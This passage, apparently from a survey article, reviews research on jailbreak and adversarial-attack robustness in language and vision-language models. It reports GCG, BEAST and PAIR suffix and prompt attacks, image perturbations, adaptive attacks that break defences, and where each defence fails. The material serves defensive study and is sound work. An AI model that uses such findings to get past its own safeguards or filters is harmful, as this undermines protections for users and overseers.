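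This is far from enough to stop a jailbreak. A 20-token suffix would affect 88% of copies even if it only replaced existing tokens, and an attacker can also add tokens or rewrite the whole request. Adding noise to embeddings certifies robustness only within a ball in embedding space, which excludes most rephrasings of a sentence.

A certificate also requires an answer that should stay the same when an attacker changes the input. For a spam filter, that answer is one of two labels. A chatbot can refuse in many different words, and two answers that start the same way may differ in whether they reveal anything dangerous. Certifying a chatbot's safety would therefore require a reliable test of which answers are harmful, as well as a list of the changes an attacker can make.

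### Adversarial training for language classifiers

Classification avoids some of these problems because it has clear right answers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) mostly tested language models as classifiers. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 14 billion.

The six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two answers, picking the more harmless of two answers, checking whether two passwords matched, and comparing the lengths of two words. A seventh test measured whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 would answer harmful requests. All the attacks added a suffix of 10 or 25 tokens. One picked the tokens at random, GCG used gradients, and BEAST built the suffix token by token without gradients. Howe and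 colleagues counted only inputs that the model had handled correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training these chat models had already received.

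Adversarial training made models of every size tested more robust. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacks to a growing collection whether or not they had succeeded, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classifiers, where it usually falls.

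Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each example costs more to process.

The protection carried over to some attacks the models hadn't trained on. Training against GCG also protected them against BEAST, a weaker attack. When Howe and colleagues moved the attacker's tokens from the end of a spam message to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones lost more. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The models had therefore learned partly to resist attacks in a particular position, which an attacker can change.

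### Do attackers or defenders gain more from computation?

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against models with different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship was close to a straight line with a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender used 100 times as much computation for training, the attacker would need only 10 times as much to keep the same success rate. At every model size tested, attackers gained an advantage when both sides doubled their computation.

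The lines for larger models lay further towards the side that favours defenders. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues well beyond the models they tested, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. They showed the trend for Pythia models on the spam task, which is much simpler than deciding whether to answer an arbitrary request.

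The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to spend compute. A developer runs adversarial training once per model, while an attacker who needs a new suffix for every input has to search for one each time. An attacker who finds one suffix that works on many inputs needs much less compute.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure to jailbreaks of chat models. Researchers usually report an attack's success rate for a fixed number of attempts, but one attempt with GCG can take many times as much computation as one with a ready-made prompt. The paper therefore counts the arithmetic operations each attack needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests.

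One study compared GCG with ready-made prompts, such as role-play and encoded requests, and with PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. For the Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, GCG needed 20 trillion operations and ready-made prompts needed 8 trillion. For the version with 7 billion parameters, GCG needed 400 trillion and ready-made prompts needed 23 trillion.

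Most of the twentyfold increase for GCG probably comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model. The larger version has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes roughly 15 times as much computation. Success rates give a clearer comparison. GCG's success rate after ten steps was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one. Making the model larger did little against ready-made prompts, the attack that needs the least computation, whose success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

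The kind of training mattered more. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. The table shows success rates within ten steps.

| Model | Ready-made prompts | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
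| Tulu 3 before chat training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After imitating example answers | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| After preference training | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 90% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B with safety reinforcement learning | 83% | 75% | 67% |

Tulu 3 was most robust after learning from example answers, and each later stage made it easier to attack. So preference training doesn't always protect a model, even though Meade and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes transferred poorly to preference-trained models. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that later training can weaken refusal when its examples include few attacks or its rewards don't take refusals into account.

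The Qwen3 results point to two partly separate weaknesses. Reinforcement learning for safety, which used attacks in ordinary language, made PAIR less successful but nearly doubled GCG's success rate. If jailbreaks in prose and suffixes of odd tokens worked in exactly the same way, training against one should have helped against both. However, the results cover only one pair of models, and GCG ran for just ten steps, a very short search compared with the up to 128 steps used by Howe and colleagues.

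Safety training also protected some subjects more than others. Attackers using ready-made prompts needed about five times as much computation to succeed on half of the requests in the best-protected subject as in the worst-protected one. An average over all requests can hide a subject where the model has little protection.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training against GCG takes a lot of compute because every training example needs its own search over tokens. A method that needs less compute uses PGD to perturb the embedding vectors of a harmful request and trains the model to refuse anyway. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, call this continuous adversarial training. The model trains on both perturbed harmful requests, where it should prefer a safe reply to a harmful one, and ordinary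 conversations, where it should remain useful.

Fu and Wang tested the method on six open chat models with 100 harmful requests. The table gives the success rates of the GCG and PAIR attacks. It also gives each chatbot's usefulness, measured by how often a judging model preferred its answer to an older model's, after adjusting for length.

| Model | GCG, before and after | PAIR, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
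|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

The method protected every model against both suffixes and readable prompts, but also made them all less useful. Mistral 7B lost the most usefulness and had one of the largest gains in robustness. A model that refuses or answers badly more often will also pass more jailbreak tests, so the success rates alone overstate the benefit.

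This training moves the embeddings of tokens already in the request by a small distance, 0.05 in these experiments, and adds no tokens. The embeddings of a suffix may lie far outside the region that the training covers, so it isn't obvious why the training should stop a suffix.

Fu and Wang studied this question in a much simpler model, a transformer with one attention layer and no softmax. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear relationship between inputs and outputs, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. During training, an attacker moves the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. During testing, an attacker changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each, to simulate an adversarial suffix.

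Their solution shows how training changes the model. Take the simplest case, with many examples and an embedding that leaves the inputs unchanged. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, the model multiplies the attacker's change by

λ/(λ² + ε²T),

where T is the total variance over all directions. Suppose there are two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.1. Without adversarial training, the multipliers are 1 and 10, so an attacker would use the second direction, in which ordinary inputs hardly vary. Training with ε = 0.3 lowers them to 0.91 and 0.92. The cost is that the model now uses only about 9% of the genuine information in the second direction. This is the same trade-off as in image classifiers that rely on faint but useful patterns.

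For the general case, Fu and Wang prove that the average squared error under attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²)·(σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴)/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The numbers σ₁ to σ_d, known as singular values, measure how much the embedding matrix stretches its input in each of d main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε lowers the bound, so perturbing embeddings during training can protect against changes to the input itself.

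The theorem is weak evidence about chatbots, because it covers a linear model that does regression and an attacker who can change numbers slightly. Realistic values of ε can also have almost no effect on its bound. With ε = 0.05, ε⁴ is about 0.000006. This lowers the bound by less than one part in 100,000 if the smallest singular value is 1, but halves the main term if that value is 0.05.

Fu and Wang also used the theorem to design a method that makes the singular values more equal. It raised Vicuna's usefulness from 36.7% to 65.1%, with slightly less protection, but lowered Llama 3.1's usefulness from 45.7% to 29.7%. These results don't cleanly test the theory, because the method also gave safety less weight in training. Changing the strength of the singular-value penalty had little consistent effect.

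A simpler possibility is that the training strengthens a model's general tendency to refuse. That would explain why the training works against attacks as different as GCG and PAIR, and why it makes the model less useful. To help test this, researchers could measure how far the training moves the model's representations of ordinary requests along the refusal direction.

### Do robust image networks protect vision-language models?

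An attacker can use PGD directly on the pixels of images given to a model, so methods from image classification may help defend models that accept images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, replaced the image network in LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with several robust ones. They tested it on describing photographs and answering questions about them, under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. The caption scores measure agreement with human-written descriptions and can exceed 100.

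| Image network | Captions, without and with attack | Correct answers, without and with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.5% → 0% |
| CLIP with later adversarial training (FARE) | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5% → 14.2% |
| Adversarial training from the start on images and text | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9% → 25.9% |
| The same, with the rest of LLaVA also trained on attacks | 92.1 → 43.5 | 49.4% → 30.2% |

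FARE protects CLIP, the image network that many of these models use, only modestly because it keeps CLIP's output close to the original so that an existing language model can still use it. Networks trained from the start on attacked images and their captions protected much better. An image classifier trained on attacks without captions gave less protection than FARE, so robustness in classification doesn't automatically carry over to these models.

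Adversarial training of the whole model failed when the image network was ordinary CLIP, which is not robust. The training lowered the caption score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero under the strong attack. Malik and colleagues conclude that the image network has to be robust before the whole model is trained.

They also report that their robust models produced much less toxic text when an attacker combined a harmful request with an altered image, although they had not trained the models against jailbreaks. The robust image network protects only the image input, so an attacker can still type a jailbreak.

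Adding random noise to each picture before the model processes it also helped models with ordinary CLIP. The improvement held against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies. But Malik and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold against a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access, so they recommend noise only when attackers don't know how the image is processed beforehand.

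### Protection inside the model and around it

Most companies that run chatbots add other safeguards to the model, such as a separate filter that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. The results above mostly measure models without filters, while a test of a finished product measures the model and its filters together. Suppose an attack makes the model give a harmful answer 20% of the time and a filter catches 95% of those answers. The attack then succeeds 1% of the time. That rate doesn't show whether the model itself has become more robust, and someone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

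Filters are also classifiers, so attackers can try to fool them, and the findings of Howe and colleagues apply to them directly. A larger filter isn't always more robust, and adversarial training helps most against attacks similar to those used in training. A filter still makes the attacker's task harder because one input has to get past both the filter and the model, though Howe and colleagues didn't test such combinations. The studies by Howe, Ehghaghi, and Fu and Wang used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the success rates they report may not apply to the largest commercial models.

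Models and filters need testing against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent language-model defences with adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had claimed near-zero success rates for attacks.

Image research had the same problem with masked gradients, and a standard test, AutoAttack, now catches many of the errors. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, in case new defences work only against AutoAttack. Jailbreak researchers share sets of harmful requests but have no comparable standard set of attacks, partly because an attacker can write anything.

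| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed change | A fixed budget, such as 8/255 per pixel value | No natural limit for jailbreaks; some tests limit edits or added tokens |
| Ground truth | The original label, although it no longer fits about 10% of strongly attacked CIFAR-10 images | Clear for classification; for chatbots, a person or another model has to judge the answer |
| Usefulness of gradients | High, because pixels can change by small steps | High for embeddings; uncertain for tokens, where testing candidates may matter more |
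| Adversarial training | Raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to about 75%, with some loss of ordinary accuracy | Greatly reduces the success of familiar attacks; protects less against new kinds and can make chatbots less useful |
| Certificates | Available for small changes, mainly in the L2 norm | Can cover a few replaced tokens, but not free rewriting |
| Reliability of evaluation | Fairly good for standard budgets, thanks to shared attacks | Lower, because attacks, judges and numbers of attempts vary, and adaptive attacks often break defences that looked strong |
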